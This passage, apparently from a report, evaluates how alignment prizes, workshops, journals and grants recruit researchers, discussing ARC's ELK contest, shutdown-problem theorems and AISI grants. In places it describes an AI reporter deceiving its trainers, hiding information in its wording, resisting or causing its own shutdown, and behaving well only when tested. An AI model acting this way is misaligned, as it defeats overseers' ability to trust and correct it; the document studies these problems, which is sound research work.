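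Turner's reply shows that a winner could be short of time, but not that the prize produced the work. He had developed whitelisting for an application to CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, and then extended it for a statistics project. He was already trying to get into the field and had other reasons to write the idea up.

Vanessa Kosoy's reply is better evidence that the prize had an effect. She said that without it she would probably have written her essay on a learning-theoretic research agenda much later or not at all. She is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but the prize seemed a suitable place for an essay. By her account, the prize affected what she wrote and when, but she didn't say that it had brought her to alignment or that she had lacked time to work on it. Still, an agenda gives other people problems to work on, and in the same thread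 she offered to spend about four hours a week mentoring new researchers on hers.

Another commenter considered writing more for the money but did nothing extra. There are few self-reports, and all come from people who were still reading about the prize after it closed, so nobody can say how common either experience was.

The best defence of the AI Alignment Prize was that it ended too soon. One commenter accepted that the prize would waste money at first by paying established researchers for work they would have done anyway. But he thought that others might start planning longer projects once they trusted the prize to continue, and that this could take more than a year. Organisers would therefore have to commit to several rounds in advance, which another commenter said would require a lot of both money and trust. The prize lasted only fourteen months and its organisers announced rounds one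 at a time, so it never tested this idea.

One of the organisers, who had also started by thinking about alignment in his spare time, came to think that a prize for the best work was probably a poor way to bring people in. He wrote that beginners need gradual rewards, and that a flatter subsidy for studying and mentoring might suit them better than a high-stakes competition. A fellowship offers something close to this. Mowshowitz also promised to write up the lessons of the prize, but a reader who later looked through his posts couldn't find a write-up.

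### What ARC got from 197 proposals

In 2022, ARC ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of making an AI system report what it knows. In ARC's example, a model called the predictor forecasts the camera footage of a room containing a diamond. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. An honest reporter does well on those cases, but so does a reporter that works out what a person watching the footage would believe.

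The two reporters give different answers when a thief places a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the untouched room. The honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the other answers that it is safe. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest reporter.

ARC gave a prize to any proposal that it thought overcame every counterexample on a list it had already published. Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers respond to changes in the predictor's state. But a dishonest reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. Its answers would then vary a great deal without being true. This counterexample was on ARC's list, so the best proposals of this kind received only an honourable mention.

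Other entrants suggested rewarding answers that help another AI system with some task. The reporter could cheat by hiding information for the other system in its choice of words, so the better proposals restricted the wording and checked the answers for consistency. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide information in details that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC had to make a new pessimistic assumption to give this reply, and it awarded these proposals a prize.

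The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The total of $274,000 is about one and a half times the stipends for a PIBBSS cohort of 20 fellows. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches that, at a high level, it had already considered. ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

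This convergence suggests that the contest was an expensive way to get new ideas. It is more encouraging for hiring, since someone who independently arrives at ARC's ideas within a few weeks can probably do ARC's kind of research. But such a contest may find people who think like ARC's researchers, and a major reason to recruit theorists is to bring in people who think differently.

Some of the strongest entrants already had close ties to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 in the first batch of awards but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By then, ARC had evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000.

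Jacob Hilton won $10,000 in that batch and another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. He now works at ARC, and AIcrowd lists him as an organiser of the 2026 contest. He is also the first author of a note on ARC's research published in December 2026, nearly five years after the ELK contest closed, so he meets the twelve-month rule for sustained research.

How much of this the contest caused depends on what Hilton was doing before January 2022, and ARC's list of winners doesn't include their employers or earlier work. If he was already working on AI safety, the contest may have helped ARC find him, but it didn't bring him into the field. If he was working on something unrelated, the contest deserves more credit. An evaluator would need his employment history and ARC's account of how it hired him. The evaluator should also look at the other winners, because those who join the organiser are much easier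 to notice than the rest.

ARC could test whether winning a prize helps people keep working on alignment by comparing the later work of entrants just above and just below the line between a $5,000 prize and a $1,000 honourable mention. These entrants may differ mostly by luck, because ARC admitted to making fuzzy judgement calls and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The comparison wouldn't show the effect of holding the contest, since both groups took part. With 32 prizes and 24 mentions, only a very large difference would be detectable.

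### A contest aimed at newcomers

The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards said their main target audience was people who had never done alignment research, and hoped the contest would identify promising researchers. They advertised prizes of up to $100,000, funded by Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000.

Entrants wrote up to 500 words on either goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, or the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable agent that lets people switch it off.

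Several researchers thought the format would put off established academics. One, who had worked extensively on the shutdown problem, said this was an essay contest and that calling it a research contest might offend people who do research for a living. Another skimmed the profiles of the four judges and found only one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference among them. He guessed more than 60% of his lab would react badly to such a panel. The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who had thought hard about the two problems, and had not designed the contest to attract established researchers. That choice is reasonable for finding students but much less suitable for a funder that wants to recruit professors.

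AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave its seven main winners between $5,000 and $16,000. The best theoretical entries were substantial. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two desirable properties of an agent conflict. His proof uses four possible actions, illustrated below with invented numbers. Each action has a probability that people shut the agent down, a score for how well the agent does its task if they do, and another score if they don't.

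| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Snyder's first condition is that, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected score. It should therefore prefer B to C, and D to A. The second condition is that the agent shouldn't sacrifice any of its score to influence whether it is shut down. If one action scores higher than another both with and without a shutdown, the agent should prefer it, so it should prefer A to B, and C to D. An agent that meets both conditions prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so its preferences are circular.

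Anyone who proposes a solution to the shutdown problem must therefore give up one of the two conditions. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the result to be useful because readers can ask which condition each new proposal gives up.

Elliott Thornley won the largest award, $16,000, for two theorems and a proposed solution. The theorems generalise earlier results by Soares and others. Roughly, they show that under certain weak conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it tries to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Thornley then looked for the condition that a designer could most safely drop, and chose completeness, which rules out a particular kind of gap in an agent's preferences.

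Suppose an agent can choose to be shut down on Monday or Tuesday, and collects ten coins either way. An indifferent agent would choose Monday if that option offered an eleventh coin. Thornley's agent would still have no preference between the two days, so it has no reason to give up coins to hasten or delay its shutdown. To train it, he would place it in the same environment many times and reward it for choosing evenly between the options. He listed several limitations, including that the agent might lose these gaps in its preferences as it became more capable.

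Thornley ended his abstract by saying that he intended to keep investigating. The results came out in July 2023, so new public work on alignment from July 2024 onwards would meet the twelve-month rule. His earlier publications matter just as much. If he worked on other subjects until the contest, he could be a strong example of a prize bringing someone into alignment research, but if he had proved the theorems before the contest, it mainly paid for work already under way. The announcement of the winners doesn't show which happened.

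Another winner, Paul de Font-Reaulx, received $5,000 for an essay on how an AI system might predict human values. Someone of the same name co-authored MoReBench, a set of tests of moral reasoning in language models, dated December 2025 in Scale Labs' *Papers*. The name is unusual, so this is probably the same person. Before counting him as someone who continued in alignment research, an evaluator would need to check his CV and decide whether tests of moral reasoning qualify.

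The contest also rewarded at least one team that can't have needed the incentive. Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer and two colleagues won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of other language models. Their entry described 154 finished datasets, with ratings from paid workers, and a team is unlikely to do that much work for a 500-word essay contest with an uncertain prize.

### Two matrix problems and the people who tried them

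ARC's 2023 prize was much narrower. ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two mathematical problems that had come up in its research. Both concern positive semidefinite (PSD) matrices, which are square tables of numbers M such that vᵀMv is never negative for any list of numbers v.

A table of correlations is a familiar example. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, then the correlation between X and Z must lie between 0.62 and 1, and any number in that range gives a valid table. Some tables can't be completed. For example, if four quantities have correlations of 0.9 between the first and second, the second and third, and the third and fourth, then the first and fourth can't have a correlation of −0.9, whatever values fill the two missing entries.

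The Alignment Research Center stated the problems as follows, allowing a small error ε in both:

1. Given m entries of an n × n matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm tell in time roughly proportional to nm whether some way of filling in the rest makes the matrix PSD?
2. Given an n × n matrix A and a set of m entries of AAᵀ, can an algorithm find a PSD matrix that agrees with those entries, also in time roughly proportional to nm?

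The second problem has an easy but slow answer, because AAᵀ is itself PSD. Computing it the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. With n = 10,000 and m = 50,000, that is a trillion steps, compared with 500 million for nm. ARC would also have paid for a proof that no fast algorithm exists, provided it was based on an assumption already in the literature. A winner could publish independently, and ARC would invite them to co-author any ARC paper in which the result was a significant part. This is an easy way to turn a prize into a collaboration, but it depends on somebody solving the problem.

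Nobody solved the problem in the Alignment Research Center's matrix completion contest, but the center made three awards of $500, according to its *Matrix completion prize results*. Elad Hazan received one for solving a related problem and pointing out a relevant paper, Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos received one for an analysis they posted as a comment, and Shalev Ben-David received one for reducing the question to computing another known quantity.

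ARC still learned something for its $1,500, concluding that the problems were hard and that it probably hadn't overlooked a simple solution. ARC had wanted its estimates of vᵀAAᵀv to be non-negative for every v, since the true value is a sum of squares. After the contest, and a related impossibility result by Eric Neyman, it decided to require this only for a particular v that comes with its own proof. So the prize helped ARC abandon an unpromising goal, which may have been more useful to it than the partial solutions.

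In January 2024, a few months after the contest, Rico Angell published a partial answer, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*. The running time of Angell's solutions grows polynomially with the precision, whereas ARC had wanted logarithmic growth, which is much slower. For an error ε of one in a million, 1/ε is a million, but its base-two logarithm is only about 20. ARC had guessed that a polynomial solution was possible but would be challenging. In the abstract, Angell gives AI alignment as the reason for studying the problems, so the contest seems to have attracted relevant work that it never paid for. But the paper appeared too soon after the contest to count as sustained research.

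Of the people who won money, Stavrianos has the clearest later connection to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC credits him in a post describing work by its researchers, visitors and collaborators. It lists the post above a review of its progress in 2025, so the post seems to date from 2025 or later, more than a year after the prize. If so, ARC gained a collaborator after spending $500 on two people, though he may have known ARC's staff or worked on alignment before he entered.

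The prize records cover only the answers Hazan, Bagchi, Ben-David and Angell gave to these problems, so we can't tell from the records whether any of them kept working on alignment. Asking the prizewinners why they took part would be worthwhile, since $500 is unlikely to have been the reason.

### When AI models do much of the work

ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge is its largest contest since ELK, and an algorithm scores most of it. Contestants estimate the average value of each neuron in the last layer of a neural network that receives random inputs from a normal distribution. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero.

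This is easy for the first layer. If the sum reaching a neuron has standard deviation σ, its average after replacing negative values with zero is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. But the values passed to the next layer are no longer normally distributed, so repeating the formula gives only an approximation, and errors can build up over 32 layers. The alternative is to average the network's results over many random inputs. With enough samples this can reach any accuracy, but each extra digit takes about a hundred times as many. The organisers set the computing budget at about 1/15,000 of what they used to calculate the reference answers.

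ARC strongly expected the best methods to work from the weights and avoid sampling, since its own methods had already beaten sampling on wide networks. It is interested in such methods because it worries that a highly capable AI system might behave well whenever somebody tested it. However, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, which is useful for ARC to know. The organisers then made the network wider and shallower for Phase 2 to give methods that work from the weights a better chance.

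One entrant's account suggests why the sampling methods won. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311, draws on what other contestants had made public. He describes a team that replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the exact value, and reports that even this version would have finished only about fifth.

Most contestants published nothing about their methods. One scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all without any public explanation. The prize money gives contestants little reason to explain. Of the $150,000 in main prizes across the two phases, $120,000 goes to the best scores and $30,000 to the most useful algorithmic ideas. *A technique census of Phase 1* also observes that people competing on score do better to keep their methods quiet. A funder looking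 for people to hire would probably want to split the money more evenly between scores and ideas.

The organisers postponed the close of Phase 2 from September to 17 October 2026, so the earliest a contestant could meet the twelve-month rule is now October 2027. They hadn't decided the Phase 1 prizes when Phase 2 opened. A contestant said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but searches turned up no announcement for either phase, although one may exist. The public scores from Phase 1 are a poor guide because, for most of that phase, the two leading entries had scores about a thousand times better than any published method could explain. The organisers eventually removed both entries.

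ARC encouraged contestants to use language models. According to jamesrahenry, in nearly every write-up from the final wave, contestants said that AI agents had run most of the experiments while a person directed and checked them. One contestant, who wrote an 82-page report, never opened a code editor during the contest and wondered whether "curious sidekick" was a fair description of his role. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (2026), Keenan Pepper of AE Studio listed the model Claude Opus 5 as co-author of his entry.

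The Alignment Research Center (ARC) promises in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) to judge a method on its quality however the contestant arrived at it, provided they disclose their use of AI models and flag any explanation they haven't checked. This makes sense if ARC wants better algorithms, but it makes the leaderboard less useful for hiring, since a high score may partly reflect how many agents someone could afford to run. In the ELK contest, ARC could reasonably assume that people who submitted clever proposals had thought of them themselves.

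The write-ups and forum discussions still contain information that a safety team would want to know about an applicant and that a ranking leaves out. One contestant found a bug that roughly doubled the computing budget, used it, and then reported it and flagged his own top-ten score as invalid. Pepper used his own computing time to create a dataset of 500,000 networks and published it, and other contestants built on it. A third team removed a component central to their design, found that it had contributed nothing while using 61% of their computing time, and published that result too.

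AI models can also help people write convincing accounts of work they barely understand. ARC plans to read the write-ups for roughly the top ten entries, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). If ARC also wanted to hire, it could spend an hour with each of those contestants in person, asking them to explain their method and how they would change it for a different network. This would probably reveal more about their understanding than the score does.

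The argument for prizes as a way of solving problems may be getting weaker as models improve. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports on an ARC conjecture closely related to the contest. The expected squared error of random sampling shrinks like 1/N as the number of samples N grows, so the errors summed over all N add up to infinity. ARC had conjectured that some estimator working from a system's internals could always do slightly better, enough to make the total finite. ARC found several cases where this is true, but an internal OpenAI model, used in a direct collaboration with ARC, found a counterexample to the general claim.

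In 2023 ARC offered $5,000 to anyone who could prove a comparable negative result about matrices, but nobody did. If ARC can increasingly put such questions to an AI model, it has less need for a contest to answer them. The main reason to offer a prize would then be to recruit people, and to judge whether it had done so, the organisers would need to know what entrants were working on beforehand. AIcrowd already requires everyone to register and accept the rules, so the organisers could add a question about previous alignment work to the registration form.

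## Workshops and conferences

Workshop organisers often keep the list of attendees private, whereas contest organisers usually publish at least the winners' names, so an outside evaluator of a workshop may have nobody to trace. Workshops are also short. A mathematician who spends three days at one and publishes on alignment two years later will have read papers, met other people and perhaps won a grant in between, and may not be able to tell what the workshop contributed. Attendees also choose to come, usually because the subject already interests them, so some might have worked on it anyway.

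A workshop lasting a few days can still change what someone works on. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, held one in London in March 2026 and summarised the talks in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI reported there that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. A complexity theorist who had been modelling the judge's mistakes as random would have learned that the model needed changing, and whom to ask for data. Some events also give theorists somewhere to publish, which matters because much conceptual work on alignment doesn't suit existing journals.

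The organisers of six events supplied these figures:

| Event | Attendance | What the organisers published afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Theory weekend at UCLA | 15 | satisfaction score |
| TAIS, Tokyo, April 2024 | 105 | feedback survey |
| ILIAD, August–September 2024 | about 120 | nine papers |
| ILIAD, August 2025 | over 100 | second set of papers |
| FAR.AI, San Diego, December 2025 | over 300 | summaries and recordings of talks |
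| FAR.AI, London, March 2026 | over 200 | summaries and recordings of talks |

### Who came to ILIAD

ILIAD is the closest thing alignment theorists have to an annual conference. Its 2024 programme had tracks on agent foundations and causal models of agents' incentives. It also had tracks on two subjects from other sciences: computational mechanics, which describes how complex systems store and process information, and singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry and statistical mechanics to study how neural networks learn. A physicist or geometer could therefore have found familiar material there.

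Most of the people on the programme were already in the field. ILIAD announced eleven speakers in advance, four of whom were leading tracks. Two others, Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, had written for the AI Alignment Prize six years earlier. Before the 2025 conference, ILIAD advertised fourteen attendees on its homepage, which is reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*. They included six of the eleven speakers from 2024: Lucius Bushnaq, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Paul Riechers, Adam Shai and John Wentworth.

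That is a return rate of at least 55% among the people who least needed recruiting. The true rate may be higher because ILIAD advertised only some of those who came. Tracking the hundred or so other 2024 attendees could show whether the conference recruits anybody, but there is no public list of them. Among the new names for 2025, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute looks like the kind of attendee to follow up, though an evaluator would first have to check what he had written on AI before he came.

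### Nine papers, then a journal

ILIAD's organisers also wanted to give theorists a venue. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) write that some academics find alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers find academia slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. They thought both criticisms had some merit. They also noted that game theory and cybernetics had each benefited from an early conference followed by a journal, though both examples are successes chosen in hindsight.

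The first issue contained nine papers. It took more than eight months, which the organisers called silly. They had randomly assigned each submitter two other papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. But enough people submitted, which had been the main uncertainty, and the organisers were happy with the quality.

For the second issue, the organisers aimed to finish reviewing within two months and offered to pay reviewers. A useful review would earn $200 and an excellent one $400, with another $100 for a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. This came to about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to reply after the conference. This is weak evidence about the effect of payment, because the conference deadline may have hurried the first reports. When the organisers described the scheme,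 they also hadn't yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of it.

The Proceedings led to a proper journal, the Alignment Journal. It has eight senior editors, including Kosoy and Murfet, and its advisers include Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Tsimerman. Jess Riedel, one of its two managing editors, helped to run the Proceedings. In the first announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, the managing editors expected to take submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. After the summer they were still inviting selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone from October.

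The Alignment Journal may do more for theorists than the Proceedings could. Workshop papers don't help much with an academic career, which is one of the journal's stated reasons for existing. It also plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and pay them, most likely $500 to $2,000 a review. On its sample schedule, a reviewer who completes an ordinary review of a 20-page paper within three weeks earns $600. This could be a cheap way to recruit people, because a probability theorist who checks every step of an alignment paper will probably understand the problem better than one who hears a talk about it. However, staff of government bodies such as AISI generally can't take the money, nor can many foreign graduate students in the United States.

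The journal would also help evaluators. It requires authors to post a preprint in a recognised archive, so work that might otherwise have appeared only on a forum becomes searchable. Its editors intend to reject papers with only a token connection to AI, which would give evaluators a second opinion on whether a paper merely relabels other work.

### Events that mix theorists with other researchers

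FAR.AI's workshops are larger than ILIAD and much more empirical. Going by the summaries, about three of the 34 speakers in the London programme presented mathematical theory. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, for instance, used the game theory of imperfect recall, in which a player can't tell which of several points in the game it has reached. If developers could put an AI system in this position, it couldn't behave well only in tests, because it wouldn't know whether it was being tested.

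The earlier San Diego event took place just before the NeurIPS conference. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes a short talk by Santosh Vempala, a theoretical computer scientist at Georgia Tech, on why language models hallucinate, and a panel of leading alignment funders. A theorist looking for a grant could have made useful contacts there. But Vempala presented work he had already done, so a later paper by him on the same subject wouldn't show that the workshop had recruited him. FAR.AI hasn't reported how many people at either event were new to alignment.

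In London, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind spoke about how theorists could be more useful to empirical researchers. He argued that many theoretical proposals have little to do with how developers train and deploy AI systems. In his view, theorists have the most impact when they choose topics practitioners care about, make testable predictions and offer concrete solutions. They should also consider the resources a method needs and how hard it is to implement. The debate theorem described earlier meets part of this standard because it specifies the resources needed, but it doesn't predict what a trained model will do.

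The Alignment Journal, by contrast, asks for claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark, and it is especially interested in ideas that might apply to future superintelligent systems. A theorist can satisfy both Shah and the journal, but it is difficult. Following Shah's advice will probably make it easier to work with a safety team, while writing for the journal may produce more theoretical papers. So it would be unfair to judge ILIAD by its collaborations alone, or FAR.AI by the number of theorems that follow.

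The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley would be a better place to test whether a workshop can recruit outsiders, since theoretical computer scientists go there anyway. An evaluator could identify speakers at its AI safety sessions who had not already published on alignment and follow them for three years. Speakers are not a random sample of attendees, but their names are usually public.

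### What feedback forms measure

Organisers mostly evaluate these events by surveying attendees soon afterwards. For example, the Tokyo conference Technical AI Safety 2024 (TAIS) aimed, among other things, to show safety research to Japanese researchers who were new to it. In *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo*, Blaine (2024) concluded from 68 survey responses that it had certainly succeeded.

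Of these 68 people, 26 described themselves as new to AI safety. They understood the talks about as well as the others did and were about as likely to report new research collaborations. Both findings are encouraging, particularly the second, but people seem to have interpreted "new" differently. Three of the 26 already worked for an AI safety organisation, and one had published research on the subject.

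The response rate is also unclear. Blaine gives it as 58%, but 68 responses from 105 attendees is 65%. At least 37 people didn't answer, so newcomers could have made up anything from 25% to 60% of the audience. Satisfaction was high in every group, which Blaine admits makes the groups hard to compare. A collaboration reported soon after a two-day conference may be no more than a promise to write. The organisers would have to ask again a year later to find out whether it led to a paper.

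The weekend at UCLA was much smaller, with fifteen participants, ten of them undergraduates. They worked in pairs on open problems in theoretical alignment and showed their ideas to Thomas Kwa, a contractor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ament, who organised the content, reported an average "net promoter score" of 8.75. A net promoter score is based on how likely people say they are to recommend something, on a scale from 0 to 10. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, so it can range from −100 to 100, and 8.75 would be mediocre. Ament presumably meant the average answer out of 10. Fifteen whole-number answers can't average 8.75, so at least three people apparently didn't respond.

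Ament also estimated that the weekend had "very roughly" doubled the number of people who had seriously tried these problems in the past year. About 15 others had answered them when applying to a research programme. The number of people who try the problems is a more useful measure than satisfaction, but it doesn't show what they achieved. All 15 participants in the weekend already had some experience of AI safety, so it may have helped them decide whether theory suited them, but it didn't introduce them to the field. The teams' written proposals had not yet received feedback when Ament described the event.

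Both groups could have learned more by asking participants at registration whom they already knew in the field, then asking them a year later whom they had written with.

### Papers, students and collaborations afterwards

Abram Demski's work is the clearest example of repeat publication. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that could change itself would choose to keep its present properties. Developers would want to know this about an AI system that can rewrite its own code. Earlier researchers studied agents that must prove their actions will meet some standard, and ran into Löb's theorem, which limits what a logical system can prove about its own reliability. Demski and his co-authors instead study agents that weigh probabilities. The paper is dated March 2025 and ILIAD hosts the file, so it is probably one of the nine in the first issue.

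Demski returned to the question in the second issue because the earlier results had relied on strong assumptions. He let the agent pass messages between its past and future selves, and proved that in decision problems he defines as fair, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. He also gave conditions under which this trust is justified. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, still found the assumptions strong, and valued the paper more for clarifying concepts than for its proofs. Herrmann seems to be the person who led the agent foundations track in 2024.

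This is follow-on work, but it doesn't show that ILIAD recruited anyone. Demski had already shared a prize for alignment research with Garrabrant in 2018, and MATS's *Abram Demski* introduces him as best known for their work together. If either of his co-authors, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, was new to alignment in 2024 and has published on it again, that would be better evidence of recruitment.

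The second issue is also a poor test of the twelve-month rule. Submissions were due on 25 June 2025, less than ten months after the first conference ended, and the organisers planned to make them public during review. An author who appeared in both issues would still need a later paper to meet the rule. The earliest that attendees could meet it is December 2026 for those who went to the San Diego workshop and March 2027 for those who went to London.

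There is no evidence that any of these events led a professor to take on a student in alignment, and few of the people ILIAD advertised could have done so. ILIAD gave a university affiliation for only two of the fourteen people it named for 2025, DeDeo and Murfet. Demski looks for fellows who can read and write proofs, but he finds them through MATS. ILIAD has since started its own fellowships, and Gietelink Oldenziel has announced three new cohorts.

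Murfet has gone further than most in working with a safety team. A mathematician who has published on algebraic geometry, he held a permanent post at the University of Melbourne and is now head of research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. But he was already a speaker at the first ILIAD conference, where Hoogland of Timaeus led the track on Murfet's own subject, singular learning theory. The conference may have strengthened his connection with Timaeus, but it probably didn't create his interest in alignment. His move also shows how the three outcomes can conflict, since a mathematician who leaves a university for a safety team usually supervises fewer doctoral students.

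Some papers credit an event in their acknowledgements. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) traces its origin to an invitation-only workshop on the risks of language models in April 2024, and thanks everyone who took part. The paper appeared in March 2025, eleven months later. It is good evidence that a workshop can produce a joint paper, but it came directly from the workshop and too soon afterwards to count as sustained research. An evaluator would have to see whether the co-authors wrote about alignment again.

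ILIAD could learn more about its own effect by using a lottery to award travel money among eligible applicants. Its organizers already warn that they may not have enough for everyone who asks. The applicants who missed out would form a fair comparison group, and some of them would presumably not attend, though anyone who could pay their own fare still could. Researchers have used random assignment to study scientific meetings in other fields. One year's applicants would be too few, so ILIAD would have to pool data from several conferences.

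## Grants and grant calls

A grant can pay a doctoral student or postdoc to work on alignment for a year or more, which prizes and workshops can't do. This matters most early in a career, because a student who writes a thesis on debate protocols leaves with papers, references and a job talk on that subject, and would lose much of that advantage by switching. The supervising professor has tenure and can return to an older subject. If grants do produce sustained research, much of it may come from students and postdocs who aren't named on the award.

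ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a grant that pays five researchers to work full time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to detect when somebody is testing it. The project is experimental, but a theory group could spend the money the same way.

The typical failure of grants is relabelling, in which researchers present their existing work as alignment research. A professor could win several hundred thousand pounds this way, and knows far better than the funder how much of the proposal is new. Relabelling is less of a risk in a contest like ARC's matrix prize, because entrants have to solve a problem the organiser has set.

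### The Alignment Project's first round

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million and gave applicants six weeks to apply. The UK government added up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them (about one in eight) and funded 60. The winners are based in eight countries, according to the UK government.

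By the time AISI announced the awards in February 2026, new backers had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, near the middle of the advertised range.

The number of applications is weak evidence of how many researchers want to work on alignment, because the first stage required only an expression of interest with a rough budget. Many academics will write one for a chance at £1 million.

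The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How to apply* lists five selection criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team is likely to deliver. None covers whether the subject is new to the applicant or whether the applicant would do the work anyway. For its smaller Challenge Fund, AISI did ask for research that would not happen without its money, according to its *Grants* page. Applicants will say they need the money, but if they also had to say what they would work on without it, an evaluator could later check their claim.

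The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invited people who had never considered alignment, but its terms suited people who could start quickly. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI pays for directly, and six to 24 months for the programme generally. Funding does not cover training, because teams should already have the skills they need. The document also warns career changers that approval is less likely without evidence of successful work "in the field", which might mean either alignment or the applicant's own discipline.

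These terms would suit someone with a relevant project already under way much better than a complexity theorist who needs six months to learn how developers train language models. They may therefore encourage applicants to relabel existing work as alignment research, though AISI softened them by allowing later start dates and extra time for recruitment.

The rules on students also weaken the best argument for grants. A grant can pay a doctoral student for work on the project, but AISI doesn't intend it to cover a full four-year PhD. Even a 24-month grant would cover only half of one, and the supervisor would have to find funding for the rest. The supervisor may therefore prefer to hire a postdoc or move an existing student onto the project temporarily.

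Grantees get regular contact with a safety team. AISI assigned every shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who spent about four weeks helping to improve the proposal. Grantees typically have a monthly call with their sponsor. These calls are a condition of the grant, so they shouldn't count as collaborations. A joint paper begun after the funding ended would be much better evidence of collaboration.

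### How many awardees are theorists

AISI has published a list of all 60 awardees, so an evaluator could look up what each of them worked on before the grant. Public announcements describe ten of the projects in enough detail for a rough first count. AISI's announcement describes three, and the ELLIS Institute's describes one. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four in Canada, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more at Stanford.

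| Lead | Subject | Theorist? |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | yes |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | making the results of training predictable | yes |
| Yonatan Kahn | simulated physics data for studying how models learn | yes |
| Ben Van Roy | a mathematical model of how training produces misalignment | yes |
| John Duchi | the data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | yes |
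| Linglong Kong | statistics of corrective training | borderline |
| Bei Jiang | estimating the risk of very rare failures | borderline |
| Zhijing Jin | game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | borderline |
| LawZero | an AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses | no |
| ELLIS Institute | whether models can tell that they are being tested | no |

Five of the ten projects have leads who clearly fit the definition of a theorist. Another three use theoretical methods, but classifying their leads would require reading the leads' earlier papers. The count also assumes that the Canadian projects are among AISI's 60. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Kong and Jiang are fellows, describes the projects as part of the Alignment Project.

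These ten projects are a poor guide to the other 50. AISI picked three to illustrate the range of the portfolio, and the other seven are included because their institutions advertised them. On this evidence alone, the number of projects led by theorists could be anything from 5 to 58. AISI told applicants it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work, so there was no quota that would narrow this range.

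At least two of the ten involve people who were already working on alignment or had already received funding for it. LawZero is a non-profit founded by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio to build safe AI. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Ganguli among the recipients of Open Philanthropy's alignment grants in April 2022. Van Roy is on two of the Stanford projects, so a count of people should include him only once.

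### Telling a new subject from a new label

The test for relabelling suggested above compares a researcher's earlier and later papers. For grants, the cutoff between the two should be the day the call opened, 30 July 2025, because people may start writing about alignment to win a grant.

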